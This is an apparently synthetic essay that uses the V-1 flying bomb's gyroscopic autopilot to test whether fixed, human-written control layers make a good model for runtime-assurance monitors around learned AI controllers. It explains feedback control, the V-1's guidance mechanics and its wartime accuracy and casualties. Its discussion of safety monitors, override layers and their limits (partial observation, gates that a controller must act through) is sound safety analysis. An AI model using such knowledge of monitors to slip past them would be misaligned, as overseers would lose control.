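# The V-1's autopilot as a precedent for fixed control layers around learned AI controllers

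## The comparison and the terms it needs

The V-1 was a pilotless, jet-powered flying bomb that Germany first fired at London on 13 June 1944. Before each launch, crews set its heading, height and flight distance. A simple autopilot, which could not learn, held it on course using gyroscopes, a magnetic compass and a barometer. The V-1 caused heavy casualties, and many concentration camp inmates and prisoners of war died building it, as Army Times recounts.

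Engineers would like neural networks to fly aircraft and steer vehicles, but they can seldom prove that a network will behave safely. Commercial aviation requires evidence of safety against any failure expected more than about once in a billion flight hours, a standard cited in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). One response is to surround the network with a small layer of hand-written control logic that engineers check beforehand. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes this as the most likely near-term way to certify such controllers until engineers can prove properties of the networks themselves. The question is whether the V-1's autopilot, which flew a real aircraft on fixed rules alone, is a good model for that layer.

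Gyroscopic autopilots were thirty years old in 1944. The American inventor Lawrence Sperry developed one between 1912 and 1914. It relied on a spinning wheel's tendency to keep its orientation. When the aircraft tilted away from the gyroscopes' original setting, a linkage opened valves, and compressed air moved the control surfaces to bring it back. The device weighed 40 pounds. HistoryNet describes its public demonstration over the Seine on 18 June 1914, when Sperry flew past the judges with both hands in the air. On the next pass his mechanic, Emil Cachin, climbed about seven feet out along the wing. The aircraft banked under his weight, and the stabiliser levelled it again. On the last pass both men stood on the wings, leaving the pilot's seat empty.

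### Control terms, by way of a thermostat

A controller is a device or program that turns measurements into actions. In a heated room, the thermostat is the controller, and the temperature on its dial is the set point, the value it has to hold. Peet's *Lecture 1*, from a course on control systems, defines the error as the desired temperature minus the sensed one. With the dial at 20 degrees and the room at 18, the error is 2, and the thermostat opens the gas valve. As the room warms, the error shrinks and the valve closes.

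This loop of measuring a difference and acting to reduce it is called feedback. A heater on a timer has no feedback, so it burns as much gas on a mild night as on a freezing one. Sperry's stabiliser used feedback, which let it correct for a man on the wing without a rule for that case.

Feedback can also do harm. Anyone who has turned a shower knob too fast has overshot from cold to scalding, and a badly chosen rule can make a machine swing further with every correction. Much of control engineering consists of choosing the rule. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to a control textbook, gives one of the commonest, in which the action *u* depends on the error *e* in three ways:

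*u* = P·*e* + I·∫*e* d*t* + D·(d*e*/d*t*)

The P, I and D terms are each scaled by a fixed number. The P term corrects in proportion to the error, but may leave some error on its own. The I term grows as long as an error persists, so it removes the error that remains. The D term responds to how fast the error is changing, which reduces overshoot.

A person wrote each of these rules, and another person can read them. A learned controller, by contrast, is usually a neural network, a large formula whose numbers a training procedure adjusts until the outputs score well on some measure. A learned thermostat might use the weather forecast and the household's habits, and it might well save gas, but nobody could find a line in it that determines what it does at four in the morning when the forecast is wrong.

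That matters for verification, which in its strict sense means proving from a mathematical model that a system meets a written requirement in every case the model covers. Suppose the requirement is that the room never falls below 15 degrees. Suppose also that the room loses 0.1 degrees an hour for each degree of difference between inside and outside, and that the open valve adds 3 degrees an hour. With the valve open, the temperature *T* changes at the rate

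d*T*/d*t* = 3 − 0.1·(*T* − *T*ₒᵤₜ).

At 15 degrees the thermostat always has the valve open, and the rate is zero or positive as long as the outside temperature is at least −15. A room that starts above 15 degrees therefore never falls below 15 on any night when the outside temperature stays at or above −15, however it varies. No list of test nights could prove this. The proof does not cover an open window, which changes the 0.1, or a thermometer hung above the stove.

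Hobbs and colleagues use "verification" more broadly, for any activity that answers the question "Did we build the system right?" They distinguish it from validation, which answers "Did we build the right system?" A thermostat designed to keep a room above 15 degrees passes verification if it provably does so, but fails validation if the household needed 18.

### Carrying out commands and overriding them

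A fixed-logic layer is a control mechanism or program with human-written rules that training does not change. It can do two quite different jobs for a controller above it.

A command-following layer carries out set points from a higher-level controller while keeping the machine stable. A thermostat, for example, holds the room at whatever temperature a learned energy-saving program sets, even 35 degrees, or as close to it as the boiler can get.

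An overriding layer checks commands and replaces any it classifies as unsafe. As a very small example, if an office thermostat is locked at a maximum of 25 degrees and a program sends it a setting of 35, the thermostat uses 25 instead. Runtime assurance is the engineering term for guarding an unproved controller in this way while it operates. A monitor determines whether each command can pass, and a trusted backup controller takes over when one can't. In the notation of Hobbs and colleagues, the layer receives the system's state *x* and a desired input *u*des, and outputs an actual input *u*act. The layer must keep the state within the safety limits and, subject to that, keep *u*act as close to *u*des as possible.

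The same article opens with a case from May 2016. A student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unproved controller was a human, as it was in the F-16 flight tests of *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026). The filter tested there changes a pilot's unsafe inputs as little as possible, and it is meant for AI operators too.

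The V-1's autopilot only followed commands. The launch crew set them, and after launch no higher-level controller, learned or otherwise, sent it any more. It also had no monitor, so if a crew had set a bearing towards a German city, the autopilot would have held it. Sperry's 1914 device was slightly closer to a guard. Although the rest of the mechanism acted on a set point, its airspeed gauge acted on a limit, triggering a correction when the aircraft was about to stall.

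The type of layer determines where a learned controller would go. In the arrangement closest to the V-1, the network sits above a command-following layer. It chooses headings and heights, as the launch crew did, and the autopilot moves the control surfaces. In the other arrangement, the network works inside an overriding layer. It may move the control surfaces itself, and the layer intervenes only near a limit. A designer can combine the two, and has some reason to, because an autopilot commanded to hold 200 metres will fly into a 300-metre hill unless something overrides it.

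### An analogy and not a line of descent

The V-1 has documented ancestors. By 1916 Sperry and his father Elmer were working on a flying bomb, and Gizmodo lists its parts: a gyroscopic stabiliser, a second gyroscope for direction, an aneroid barometer for height, motors to move the controls, and a gear that counted engine revolutions and was supposed to send the aircraft into a dive at a preset number. The V-1's specification was nearly the same. HistoryNet credits Sperry's wartime research with Charles Kettering with the guidance principles of the German weapon, but doesn't explain how they reached Germany. Åström's lecture *Ships and Aerospace* gives a firmer link. Askania, the Berlin firm that later supplied the V-1's guidance, tested an aircraft autopilot in 1927 with disappointing results, because the magnetic compass was usable only when its readings were averaged over time. The autopilot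 improved greatly after the firm licensed a gyroscope from Sperry.

Nothing similar connects the V-1 to runtime assurance. Engineers who tell that field's history begin decades later:

- Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, a paper on the industry standard for unmanned aircraft, start with the Simplex architecture of 1998, in which a simple trusted controller protects a more capable one. They also credit Lui Sha's 2001 phrase for the idea, "simplicity to control complexity".
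- TII's *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance* (2024) traces the term itself to 1999.
- Skoog, in *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, opens NASA's research timeline with F-16 work in the 1980s.
- Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, name earlier uses in aviation, among them ground collision avoidance, integrity checks on satellite navigation signals and engine monitoring.

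None of these accounts mentions the V-1. Writers who do call it a forerunner mean a forerunner of later weapons. Army Times, for instance, would call it the first suicide drone. The link to learned controllers is therefore an analogy. If engineers had modeled their safety layers on the V-1, their later experience would provide some test of its example. Instead, the comparison is only as good as the match between the two cases, which has to be argued step by step.

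### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the case for the V-1 as a model runs as follows.

1. A fixed mechanism flew an aircraft without learning.
2. Its task could be written in a few measured quantities.
3. Its behaviour could therefore be checked in advance.
4. Such a layer keeps its guarantee whatever commands come from above.
5. The dangers of learned controllers are of the kind it can guard against.

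If all five hold, a designer can put any learned controller above or inside such a layer and rely on the layer for safety.

Premise 1 is well supported even without the V-1. In 1914, Sperry's aircraft flew level with nobody in the pilot's seat. In September 1947, a C-54 transport crossed the Atlantic using a Sperry autopilot that took instructions from punched cards. According to Åström, no human touched the controls from the start until the landing. The cards also controlled the flaps, landing gear and wheel brakes.

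The few measured quantities in premise 2 are a compass heading, an air pressure and a count of distance flown. They describe the autopilot's task accurately, but hitting London also required people to choose the target, work out the bearing and allow for the wind before launch. The autopilot's task was easy to write down partly because people had already done this harder work on the ground. Designers usually include a learned controller because they want it to handle the hard parts of a task.

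The "could" in premise 3 refers to what such a mechanism permits, so the premise is little evidence of how anyone checked the V-1 in 1943. An engineer today can write equations for a machine like the V-1 and prove things about them, but its designers had less theory to work with. Åström quotes Winfried Oppelt, who worked on German autopilots in the 1930s and 1940s, as recalling that in those early years there was no general theory of flight control and nobody knew that all control problems followed the same rules. When one rival autopilot performed surprisingly well in tests in the mid-1930s, nobody could explain why. The mathematics of aircraft stability had been in print since 1911, but the British aerodynamicist Melvill Jones wrote in 1935 that designers rarely used it because the computations were too laborious.

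The V-1 does not support premise 4, because an autopilot that holds any bearing a crew sets provides steadiness, not safety under any command. Support for the premise has to come from layers that can override a controller. Hobbs and colleagues write that a properly assured layer keeps the whole system safe for all time, regardless of the controller it guards, and that engineers need not repeat the proof when that controller changes. They caution that the proof concerns a model and no longer holds when the real machine differs significantly from it. They also advise against using such a layer as a substitute for some confidence in the controller itself. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) call this guarantee "separation", because the safety case is made for the gate rather than for whatever proposes the actions. They argue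 that nobody had stated precisely when separation holds, and that one widely used way of checking commands breaks it. One of their own conditions is that the learned controller can act on the machinery only through the gate.

I would put the most weight on premise 5, if only because the V-1 has least to offer there.

 

Hobbs and colleagues write a safety requirement as an inequality on the state of the system. For two aircraft in formation at the same height, the requirement might be that the distance between them minus 30 metres never falls below zero. Someone must be able to write the inequality, and sensors must supply the numbers in it. A dive towards the ground fits this form well. But a learned controller that mistakes a hospital for a depot may stay within every limit on height, speed and acceleration, as would a V-1 set for the wrong city.

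## How the V-1's autopilot held heading and height

The textbook *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery* describes two functions of a missile's guidance system, which are to stabilise the missile about a desired flight path and to orient it towards a target. The V-1's autopilot only stabilised the missile, because the launch crew had already worked out where the path should lead.

Nearly all of the machinery ran on compressed air, which spun the gyroscopes, carried signals between them, moved the control surfaces and pushed fuel to the engine. A bad leak could therefore have disabled all of these at once. The most detailed description is in a US ordnance manual, which Bulletpicker's *ordnance pamphlets* dates to 1946 and ww2data's *German Explosive Ordnance* (2019) transcribes. Two spherical bottles, each 21½ inches across, held the air at about 2,100 pounds per square inch, although some later accounts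 give only 900. At the manual's figure, the air would have taken up roughly 24 cubic metres at ordinary pressure, about the volume of a small bedroom.

Accounts differ on how many gyroscopes the autopilot had. The manual lists three: a main gyro and two smaller rate gyros. The British Ministry of Aircraft Production also gave three in a wartime account reported in Time's *How the Robomb Works*. *The V 1 gyro platform* (Bauer, 2013) shows photographs of a three-gyro unit from a V-1 that crashed near the Dutch village of Holten. The neural-network researcher Yann LeCun gives two, one for roll and one for pitch, in a comment that Jurvetson (2022) reproduces in *v 1 cruise missile guidance system*. That is probably a slip, but LeCun makes a fair point that a hobbyist could now do the whole job with a $3 sensor chip, a few cheap servomotors and a $3 microcontroller running about two pages of code.

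### From the gyroscope to the rudder

A gyroscope's wheel is mounted in nested pivoting rings, called gimbals, which let the aircraft turn around it. The V-1's main gyro spun at about 30,000 revolutions a minute, according to a German wartime instruction film cited by Bauer. A lock held the gyro's axis fixed relative to the airframe during launch and released it at the end of the ramp, so its initial reference was the ramp's direction.

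Suppose that a gust now swings the nose to the right. In ww2data's manual the correction runs as follows:

1. The gyro's axis keeps its direction, so the angle between the gyro and the airframe changes.
2. A cam and linkage on the gimbal turn this change of angle into a sideways movement of a small air nozzle.
3. The nozzle blows at two holes side by side. As it moves off centre, more air enters one hole and less enters the other.
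4. A tube runs from each hole, and the difference in pressure between the tubes controls a piston that moves the rudder. The power to move it comes from the air bottles.
5. The rudder pushes the nose back to the left. As the error shrinks, the nozzle returns to the middle and the pressures even out.

In this loop, the gyro's direction is the set point and the nozzle's offset is the error. Åström notes that Askania already had experience with industrial controllers built around this kind of jet nozzle, and the company used one in its 1927 aircraft autopilot.

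It is less clear how closely the rudder followed the error. In a survey of missile control for the US Army Air Forces (Dryden, Pickering and colleagues, 1946), Pickering explained that even a small error can drive the rudder violently to its limit if nothing measures the rudder's position. Designers therefore usually add a second, smaller feedback loop, which stops the motor once the rudder has moved in proportion to the error. The manual mentions no such loop in the V-1. Pickering also advised against air-driven pistons, which the V-1 used, because air compresses and cushions the movement. Treating the rudder angle as exactly proportional to the error is therefore an idealisation.

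### Steering without ailerons

The V-1 had no ailerons, the hinged wing surfaces that move in opposite directions to bank most aircraft. It also lacked dihedral, the slight upward angle of the wings that helps many aircraft roll level again after a disturbance. The rudder therefore had to correct both roll and heading, so its signal had to depend on both.

The tilt of the main gyro made this possible. Its spin axis lay in the aircraft's vertical plane of symmetry, tilted about 30 degrees from the horizontal. The inner gimbal pivoted about a line in the same plane, at right angles to the spin axis, so that line also leaned about 30 degrees from the vertical. The manual describes this geometry but doesn't explain its effect, which can be worked out with a little trigonometry.

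A gimbal registers a small rotation of the airframe in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the rotation's axis and its own. Yaw, the swing of the nose to left or right, is a rotation about the vertical, 30 degrees away from the gimbal's axis. Roll is a rotation about the fore-and-aft line, 60 degrees away. If ψ is the heading error and φ is the angle of bank, both positive to the right, the gimbal angle that moves the nozzle is

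*s* = ψ·cos 30° + φ·cos 60° ≈ 0.87ψ + 0.5φ.

When the nose is 4 degrees off to the right, the signal is about 3.5 degrees. A 4-degree bank to the right gives a 2-degree signal in the same direction, and either signal produces left rudder. The two signals have the same direction only if the front end of the spin axis points up. If it pointed down, a bank to the right would produce right rudder, which would make the bank worse. Left rudder swings the nose left, and during the swing the right wing moves through the air faster than the left one, so it gains lift and rises.

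Yaw and roll can cancel in this formula. If the aircraft is banked 10 degrees right with its nose 5.8 degrees left of course, *s* is zero and the rudder stays centred. But the bank turns the aircraft to the right, so within moments the heading error shrinks, *s* becomes positive and the rudder starts to level the wings. *s* can stay at zero only if the aircraft is level and on course.

The V-1 had no banking mechanism because of a clever coupling between roll and yaw. *The V1 Flying Bomb*, a page hosted by Monash University, correctly credits a coupling but describes it as one of "pitch, roll and the sensors". Pitch turned the airframe about the outer gimbal's axis, which ran straight across the aircraft, and the signal from that gimbal went to the elevators.

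### Correcting the gyro

A gyroscope holds its direction less accurately over twenty minutes than over one. Friction in the bearings slowly pushes it off, and even a perfect gyroscope would appear to drift because the earth rotates. At London's latitude, one with a level axis would appear to swing by about 12 degrees an hour, or nearly 4 degrees over a 130-mile flight at 400 miles an hour.

Askania had found in 1927 that only the average reading of a magnetic compass is reliable. The V-1 steered by its gyro from second to second and used the compass to correct the gyro's drift over minutes.

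The compass in the nose had a cam on its shaft. When the missile strayed from its magnetic course, the cam's edge partly blocked the air between one of two pairs of jets. The resulting pressure difference worked a relay that switched on one of two electromagnets beside the gyro. A spinning wheel turns at right angles to a push, a motion called precession, so the magnet slowly swung the gyro's axis left or right, and the rudder turned the missile to follow it. US naval intelligence described the same chain, from compass to gyro to servo, in C.I.C.'s *The Flying Bomb* (August 1944), based on fragments and unexploded bombs found in England.

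Two brass strips separately corrected any drift from the gyro's 30-degree tilt. After the air had spun the wheel, it escaped through vents on both sides of a bearing housing. The strips hung like pendulums over the vents, partly covering them. If the axis drifted up or down from its set angle, the strips still hung straight down, so they covered more of the vents on one side than on the other. The uneven exhaust pushed the gyro sideways, and precession turned that push into a vertical movement that returned the axis to its set angle.

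These two devices match a general rule in Pickering's chapter. He wrote that something else must correct the gyroscope on long flights, and he named the magnetic compass and the average position of a pendulum as ways to do it.

### The heading loop as an equation

The heading control can now be written down. Leave out the bank and let δ be the rudder angle, positive when it pushes the nose to the right. Then

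δ = −*a*·ψ − *b*·(dψ/d*t*).

The number *a* sets how much rudder a given heading error produces, and *b* sets how much a given rate of turn produces. The minus signs make the rudder act against both. The heading-error and turn-rate terms are the P and D terms of the general control rule. According to Åström, the engineer Nicolas Minorsky published this law for ships in 1922, along with several others.

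The control law has no I term, so the compass had to remove lasting errors. If one wing was slightly heavy, for example, the aircraft needed a little rudder all the time, and the *a* term alone could supply it only with a constant heading error. The compass detected that error and kept moving the gyro until the aircraft was back on course with the rudder still slightly deflected.

To find out what the rule does, one also needs to know how the aircraft responds. In the simplest model, the rudder gives the nose an angular acceleration in proportion to its angle, and nothing else resists the turn:

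d²ψ/d*t*² = *g*·δ,

where *g* measures how powerful the rudder is. Substituting the control rule gives

d²ψ/d*t*² + *g*·*b*·(dψ/d*t*) + *g*·*a*·ψ = 0.

This is the equation of a weight on a spring, with the *a* term acting as the spring and the *b* term as friction. The natural frequency, ω = √(*g*·*a*), is the rate at which the nose would swing without friction. The damping ratio, ζ = *g*·*b*/(2ω), measures how quickly the swing dies out. At 0 the swing never dies out, and at 1 or more the nose returns to its course without crossing it.

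The numbers in this example are round ones, not the V-1's. If *g*·*a* is 1 per second squared, the natural frequency is 1 radian per second. With no rate term, a nose that starts 10 degrees off course has an error of 10·cos *t* degrees after *t* seconds. It is turning fastest when it crosses the course, after about 1.6 seconds, because the rudder has been pushing it that way the whole time and centres only as the error reaches zero. It then swings 10 degrees off on the other side and comes back, repeating the cycle every 2π seconds, or about 6.3.

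With a rate term *g*·*b* of 1.4 per second, the damping ratio is 1.4/2 = 0.7. As the nose approaches its course, the rate term outweighs the shrinking error term, and the rudder moves to the other side before the error reaches zero. The nose noticeably overshoots the course only once, by less than half a degree.

| Time (seconds) | Heading error without rate term | Heading error with rate term |
|---|---|---|
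| 0 | 10° | 10° |
| 1.6 | 0° | 4.4° |
| 3.1 | −10° | 0.2° |
| 4.7 | 0° | −0.4° |
| 6.3 | 10° | −0.1° |

A real airframe has some friction of its own, because the air resists the swinging of the tail. One might expect this to stop the endless swing without any help from a rate term. Pickering's analysis in Dryden and colleagues explains why designers could not count on it. Every control system acts with a delay. If the rudder responds to the error as it was a moment ago, it keeps pushing for a moment too long in each swing and adds energy to it. For a short delay Δ*t*, the delayed error is roughly ψ − Δ*t*·(dψ/d*t*), and with no rate term the loop becomes

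d²ψ/d*t*² − *g*·*a*·Δ*t*·(dψ/d*t*) + *g*·*a*·ψ = 0.

The friction term is now negative. With the round numbers above, a delay of a tenth of a second makes each swing about 37 per cent wider than the last. The airframe's own friction can offset this, but not if the response to the error is too strong or the delay is too long. An autopilot can therefore make an aircraft unstable even if it is stable with its controls locked. With the rate term included, the same delay does almost no harm, and the damping ratio stays at about 0.7. The compressible air in the V-1's pistons was a likely source of such delay.

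Pickering also considered a control with only a rate term. It resists every turn, so the flight is stable, but it doesn't hold the aircraft to a particular heading, and the aircraft slowly drifts. The *a* term steers the aircraft back to its set course, and the *b* term stops it from swinging about that course. For any positive *a* and *b*, the idealised loop without delay provably settles.

Ship designers had learned this by experience. Early attempts to steer ships automatically with proportional control alone failed, and James Henderson solved the problem in 1913 by adding a response to the rate of turn, measured with a gyro. In 1923 trials of Minorsky's control law on the battleship USS *New Mexico*, the ship wandered by about 6 degrees, partly because of an unexpected effect in the rudder engine. Increasing the rate term cut this to 2 degrees, and adding a term for angular acceleration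 cut it to a sixth of a degree. Åström also quotes Elmer Sperry's description of a good helmsman, who backs off the helm and puts it over the other way before the ship reaches its heading.

### How the rate gyros worked

The V-1 got its rate term from the smaller gyros, one for turning and one for pitching. A rate gyro's wheel spins in a frame that can tilt only a little, against a leaf spring. When the aircraft turns, it forces the wheel's axis to turn with it instead of keeping a fixed direction in space, and precession tilts the frame. A faster turn produces a stronger force, which tilts the frame further before the spring balances it, so the amount of tilt measures the rate of turn.

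The frame carried its own nozzle and pair of holes, and the tubes from these holes joined the tubes from the main gyro. Joining the tubes added the two pressure differences, as the heading equation requires, and the rudder's piston responded to the sum. A weaker spring would have given a larger *b*.

According to ww2data's manual, these gyros were meant to prevent jerkiness and "hunting", the engineers' word for the endless swing in the table. Each gyro's frame also had an air dashpot, a small piston that slows movement, so the signal was a slightly delayed and smoothed version of the true rate of turn. The equation ignores this delay and smoothing. A manual for Sperry's ship autopilot, which Åström quotes, recommends smoothing the rate signal with a filter in rough seas, because otherwise the rudder swings with every wave, adding drag and wear without improving the course.

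### Holding a height through the gyro

The elevators, the hinged surfaces on the horizontal tail, had the same equipment as the rudder. The main gyro's outer gimbal moved a second nozzle when the aircraft pitched up or down, a second rate gyro supplied the damping, and a second piston moved the elevators.

On its own, this loop would have held an angle but not a height, and small errors in angle add up to large errors in height over a long flight. Pickering judged that a gyroscope alone could not keep an aircraft within 1,000 feet of its height over 100 miles. A simple calculation supports this, since an error of about a tenth of a degree in the flight path is enough to exceed that limit. He recommended adding an altimeter, preferably a barometric one because it is simpler than radio.

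The V-1 sensed its height with an aneroid barometer, in which a spring balances the pressure of the atmosphere on a diaphragm. The crew changed the spring's tension by turning a knob marked in millibars from 700 to 1,000. The barometer controlled the elevators indirectly, through a small air-driven servo that tilted the framework holding the main gyro.

As the missile climbed, the outside pressure fell, the diaphragm moved and the framework tilted upwards. The gyro's axis stayed where it was, so the nozzle moved relative to its holes as if the missile had pitched up too far. The elevators went down and the climb became shallower. At the chosen pressure, the nozzle was centred when the missile was flying level. If the missile later sank, the framework tilted the other way and the nose came up.

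The mechanism therefore converted an error in pressure into a desired angle of climb:

θ*set* = *k*·(*p* − *p*set),

where *p* is the outside pressure, *p*set is the pressure on the dial and θ*set* is the angle that the pitch loop then holds. For illustration, let *k* be 1 degree for every 10 millibars and set the dial to 900. At 950 millibars the aircraft climbs at 5 degrees, at 920 it climbs at 2 degrees, and at 900 it flies level. At 400 miles an hour it would close nearly two thirds of the remaining gap every half minute, as long as the engine could sustain the climb. The approach to the final height is gradual, because the demand for climb fades as the height comes right.

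Sources give various limits for this height:

- C.I.C. gives a maximum of 10,000 feet, which matches the 700-millibar end of the manual's dial in a standard atmosphere.
- Time gives a range of 2,000 to 5,000 feet, or about 940 to 840 millibars. This may have been the range that crews used in practice.
- The scale on Bauer's unit runs from 750 to 1,050, presumably in millibars, with a top setting near 8,000 feet. Versions of the instrument evidently differed.

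The pitch loop is a simple command-following layer. The barometer sets the target pitch angle, and the loop alone keeps the aircraft steady at that angle. The compass supplies set points to the heading loop in the same way. Both loops act faster than the instruments that guide them, and they work the same way whatever the source of their set points.

In December 1945, Pickering suggested that a V-1 type of missile could fly an evasive, zigzag course if a clockwork mechanism fed a programme of turns into the autopilot. He added that a radio receiver or a homing device could supply the commands instead. Such signals need very little energy, he noted, because the autopilot provides the force. A learned controller that chose headings and heights would feed its commands into the autopilot at the same point.

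### The opening turn and the distance counter

The V-1 had a clockwork timer that could command a single turn after launch, so the crew did not have to point the ramp at the target and an observer could not trace the flight path straight back to the ramp. After a delay that gave the missile time to gain height and speed, the clock switched on one of the gyro's two electromagnets for up to 60 seconds. The gyro precessed and the missile turned to follow it. At the end of the turn, the clock connected the compass.

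ww2data's manual gives an adjustable turn rate of about 0.1 to 1 degree per second, so the largest possible turn, over a full minute, was about 60 degrees. C.I.C. gives about 40 degrees for a full minute, which is well within that range. Unlike the rest of the steering, the clock used no feedback from the heading it was meant to reach. It ran for a set period, and the compass then corrected any remaining error.

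A two-bladed propeller on the nose, about 10 centimetres long, tracked the distance flown by turning a counter down from a number the crew had set. When the counter reached zero, an electrical contact fired a small charge. This released a spring-loaded lever that forced the elevators into the dive position and locked them there, ending the gyro's control of pitch. The propeller measured distance through the air, so a headwind or tailwind changed the distance covered over the ground.

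### Built-in rules, settings and measurements

The following table separates what the designers built in, what the launch crew chose and what the instruments measured during the flight.

| Function | Built in | Crew's settings | Measurements in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | Rudder response to error and to rate of turn; mixing of yaw and roll | Magnetic course | Magnetic heading; combined yaw and roll relative to the gyro; rate of turn |
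| Height | Frame tilt per millibar; elevator response to pitch error and pitch rate | Air pressure | Air pressure; pitch relative to the gyro; rate of pitch |
| Gyro's tilt | Angle of about 30 degrees; shape of the vents | None | Direction in which the brass strips hang |
| Opening turn | Sequence of delay, turn and compass control | Delay, duration, direction and rate | Time since the clock started |
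| Distance | Gearing of the counter; dive mechanism | Starting count | Turns of the propeller |

The crew had seven settings, four of which concerned the opening turn. When the ramp already pointed the right way, they only had to get the other three right: a course, a pressure and a count. According to an instruction on the clock in Bauer's photographs, the time marks should be set to zero for a direct course to the target, and the position of the left-right switch does not matter.

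## What the V-1 could not sense, and how often it missed

An autopilot can hold all its set points and still miss its target. The V-1 was supposed to hit London, but no instrument on board measured its position. The compass measured the direction of the nose, which differs from the direction of travel in a crosswind. The counter measured distance through the air, not over the ground. The barometer measured air pressure, which at any given height changes with the weather.

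### Drift that no instrument measured

Suppose a V-1 has to fly 225 kilometres at 600 km/h, which takes 0.375 hours, or 22.5 minutes. A crosswind of 20 km/h is blowing that was not in the forecast. By the end of the flight, the air has carried the missile sideways by

20 km/h × 0.375 h = 7.5 km.

The autopilot has worked perfectly, keeping the nose pointed in the commanded direction all the way, so the rudder has had no heading error to correct. Once an aircraft is moving along with a steady wind, the air meets its nose head-on, just as on a calm day. A V-1 on its planned track and one 7.5 km to the side would therefore have the same readings on every instrument. This problem, called partial observation, also limits safety layers that depend on sensors.

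A headwind of 20 km/h causes an equal error along the route. The counter reaches zero after 225 km of air has passed, but the missile has covered only 217.5 km of ground. In both cases the miss is

*w*·*D*/*v*,

where *w* is the unforecast wind, *D* the distance through the air and *v* the airspeed. A slower missile spends longer in the wind and drifts further. At 555 km/h, the average speed given by Evans and Delaney, in *The V1 (Flying Bomb) attack on London (1944–1945)*, the same wind causes a miss of 8.1 km. Problems with mass production lowered the V-1's speed as well as its accuracy, according to Werrell (1985), in *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile*.

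The crews could allow for any wind they knew about. *The Military Utility of German Rocketry During World War II* (Kloeppel, 1997) describes how they set the counter after receiving the final weather report. Nothing updated it in flight. The missile could correct its path after a gust swung its nose, but not when a steady wind carried the whole aircraft along, so Kloeppel's statement that it corrected its path when it met side winds is only partly true.

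Errors in height mattered less. Near sea level, one millibar corresponds to about 8 metres of height, so if the surface pressure was 10 millibars lower than the crew had assumed, the missile flew about 80 metres too low. It normally flew at 600 to 900 metres, and the hills between the Channel and London are under 300 metres high, so it would still clear them. The barometer could not detect hills, so whoever chose the height setting had to know the terrain.

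The few quantities the V-1 measured (premise 2) therefore did not include its position. Hitting London depended on position, so a weather forecast had to substitute for the missing measurement.

### Crashes and misses

In July 1943, a test V-1 flew 152 miles and came down half a mile from its target. Later tests showed that such accuracy was unusual. The Germans fired 258 V-1s in tests between 18 August and 26 November 1944. They counted a flight as successful if the missile landed within 30 km of the aiming point at a range of 225 km, or within 15 km at a range of 100 km. Werrell reports that 81 of the missiles (31.4 per cent) succeeded. This standard was loose, since a circle with a radius of 30 km covers about one and a half times the area of London's wartime civil defence region.

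The Germans attributed at least 35 per cent of the failures, or about 62 missiles, to premature crashes. If the figure was exactly 35 per cent, excluding those missiles raises the success rate only to 41 per cent, and most of the failures were missiles that flew for some time and came down in the wrong place.

About 20 per cent of all V-1s were defective. They exploded on the ramp, crashed soon after take-off or wandered far off course. The launching equipment caused some of the trouble, and lengthening the ramp from 138 to 170 feet cut the accident rate from 9 per cent to 2. Accidents probably killed more Germans than Allied bombing of the V-1 organisation, which killed 185.

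According to the British official history, Collier's *The Defence of the United Kingdom* (1957), two thirds of the launch sites had not yet fired a trial shot on the first night of the campaign. The crews launched ten missiles, of which five crashed almost immediately and one disappeared. One of the remaining four killed six people at Bethnal Green in east London, and none of the other three came within 22 miles of the city, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Three nights later the crews were better prepared and launched 244 missiles at London by the following noon. Of these, 45 crashed soon after leaving the ramps, 73 reached Greater London, and one came down in Norfolk.

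These failures qualify premise 1. A fixed mechanism did fly an aircraft without learning, but unreliably, and many of the failures had causes outside its control rules. A proof that the heading loop settles would not have ruled out failures caused by a ramp that was too short or a badly made part.

Evans and Delaney, who reconstructed the whole campaign from British archives in 2018, give totals from which one can work out what happened to the missiles launched against Britain:

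| Outcome | Missiles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Failed before becoming a threat | 2,813 | 27% |
| Destroyed by the defences | 3,986 | 38% |
| Landed outside the London region | 1,167 | 11% |
| Hit the London region | 2,420 | 23% |

Of the missiles that flew properly and got past the defences, about two thirds hit London. The total includes a small number that the Germans aimed at Southampton and other cities, so the hit rate for those aimed at London was slightly higher.

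Impacts within London were widely scattered. Werrell gives an average miss for ramp-launched missiles of 7.9 miles (12.7 km) in July 1944 and 11.4 miles (18.3 km) in August. Evans and Delaney estimate that half the impacts were within 12.5 km of Tower Bridge, the presumed aiming point. Their estimate excludes every missile that missed the London region, so it overstates the V-1's accuracy.

British engineers estimated that the guidance system itself caused an error of only about 3.5 km over a 240 km flight. Evans and Delaney treat this as part of the average offset from the target, not as scatter, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that much of the miss came from things the autopilot did not control, such as the wind.

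Missiles launched from bombers over the North Sea were less accurate. In September, only half of them came down within 24 miles of the aiming point. The counter measured distance from the launch point, so any mistake the bomber's crew made about their position also shifted the point of impact.

### Why poor accuracy was enough

The London civil defence region covered 1,869 square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of 24.4 km. A missile could miss Tower Bridge by 20 km and still hit a residential street. The inner County of London had 16 per cent of the region's area, 38 per cent of its people and 40 per cent of the impacts. Evans and Delaney conclude that the V-1 was accurate enough for its purpose of terrorising the population and destroying buildings.

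The V-1s killed 6,184 civilians in Britain and seriously injured 17,981. The deadliest impact, on 18 June, killed 121 people at the Guards' Chapel near Buckingham Palace. The chapel is more than 4 km from Tower Bridge, which no V-1 hit. On the Continent, V-1s killed another 3,736 civilians and 947 military personnel.

The V-1's poor accuracy was clearer against smaller targets. The Germans aimed about 4,900 V-1s at Antwerp, whose port was supplying the Allied armies, and only 211 fell within the port complex. This was partly due to Antwerp's defences, which destroyed 64 per cent of the missiles that threatened it.

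The V-1's designers could reduce its task to a course, a pressure and a count partly because its users accepted misses of many kilometres and did not care whom it killed. This seriously weakens premise 2 as a guide to other machines. An aircraft that has to reach a particular runway must measure its position or get a measurement from somebody else.

### Adjusting the aim from the ground

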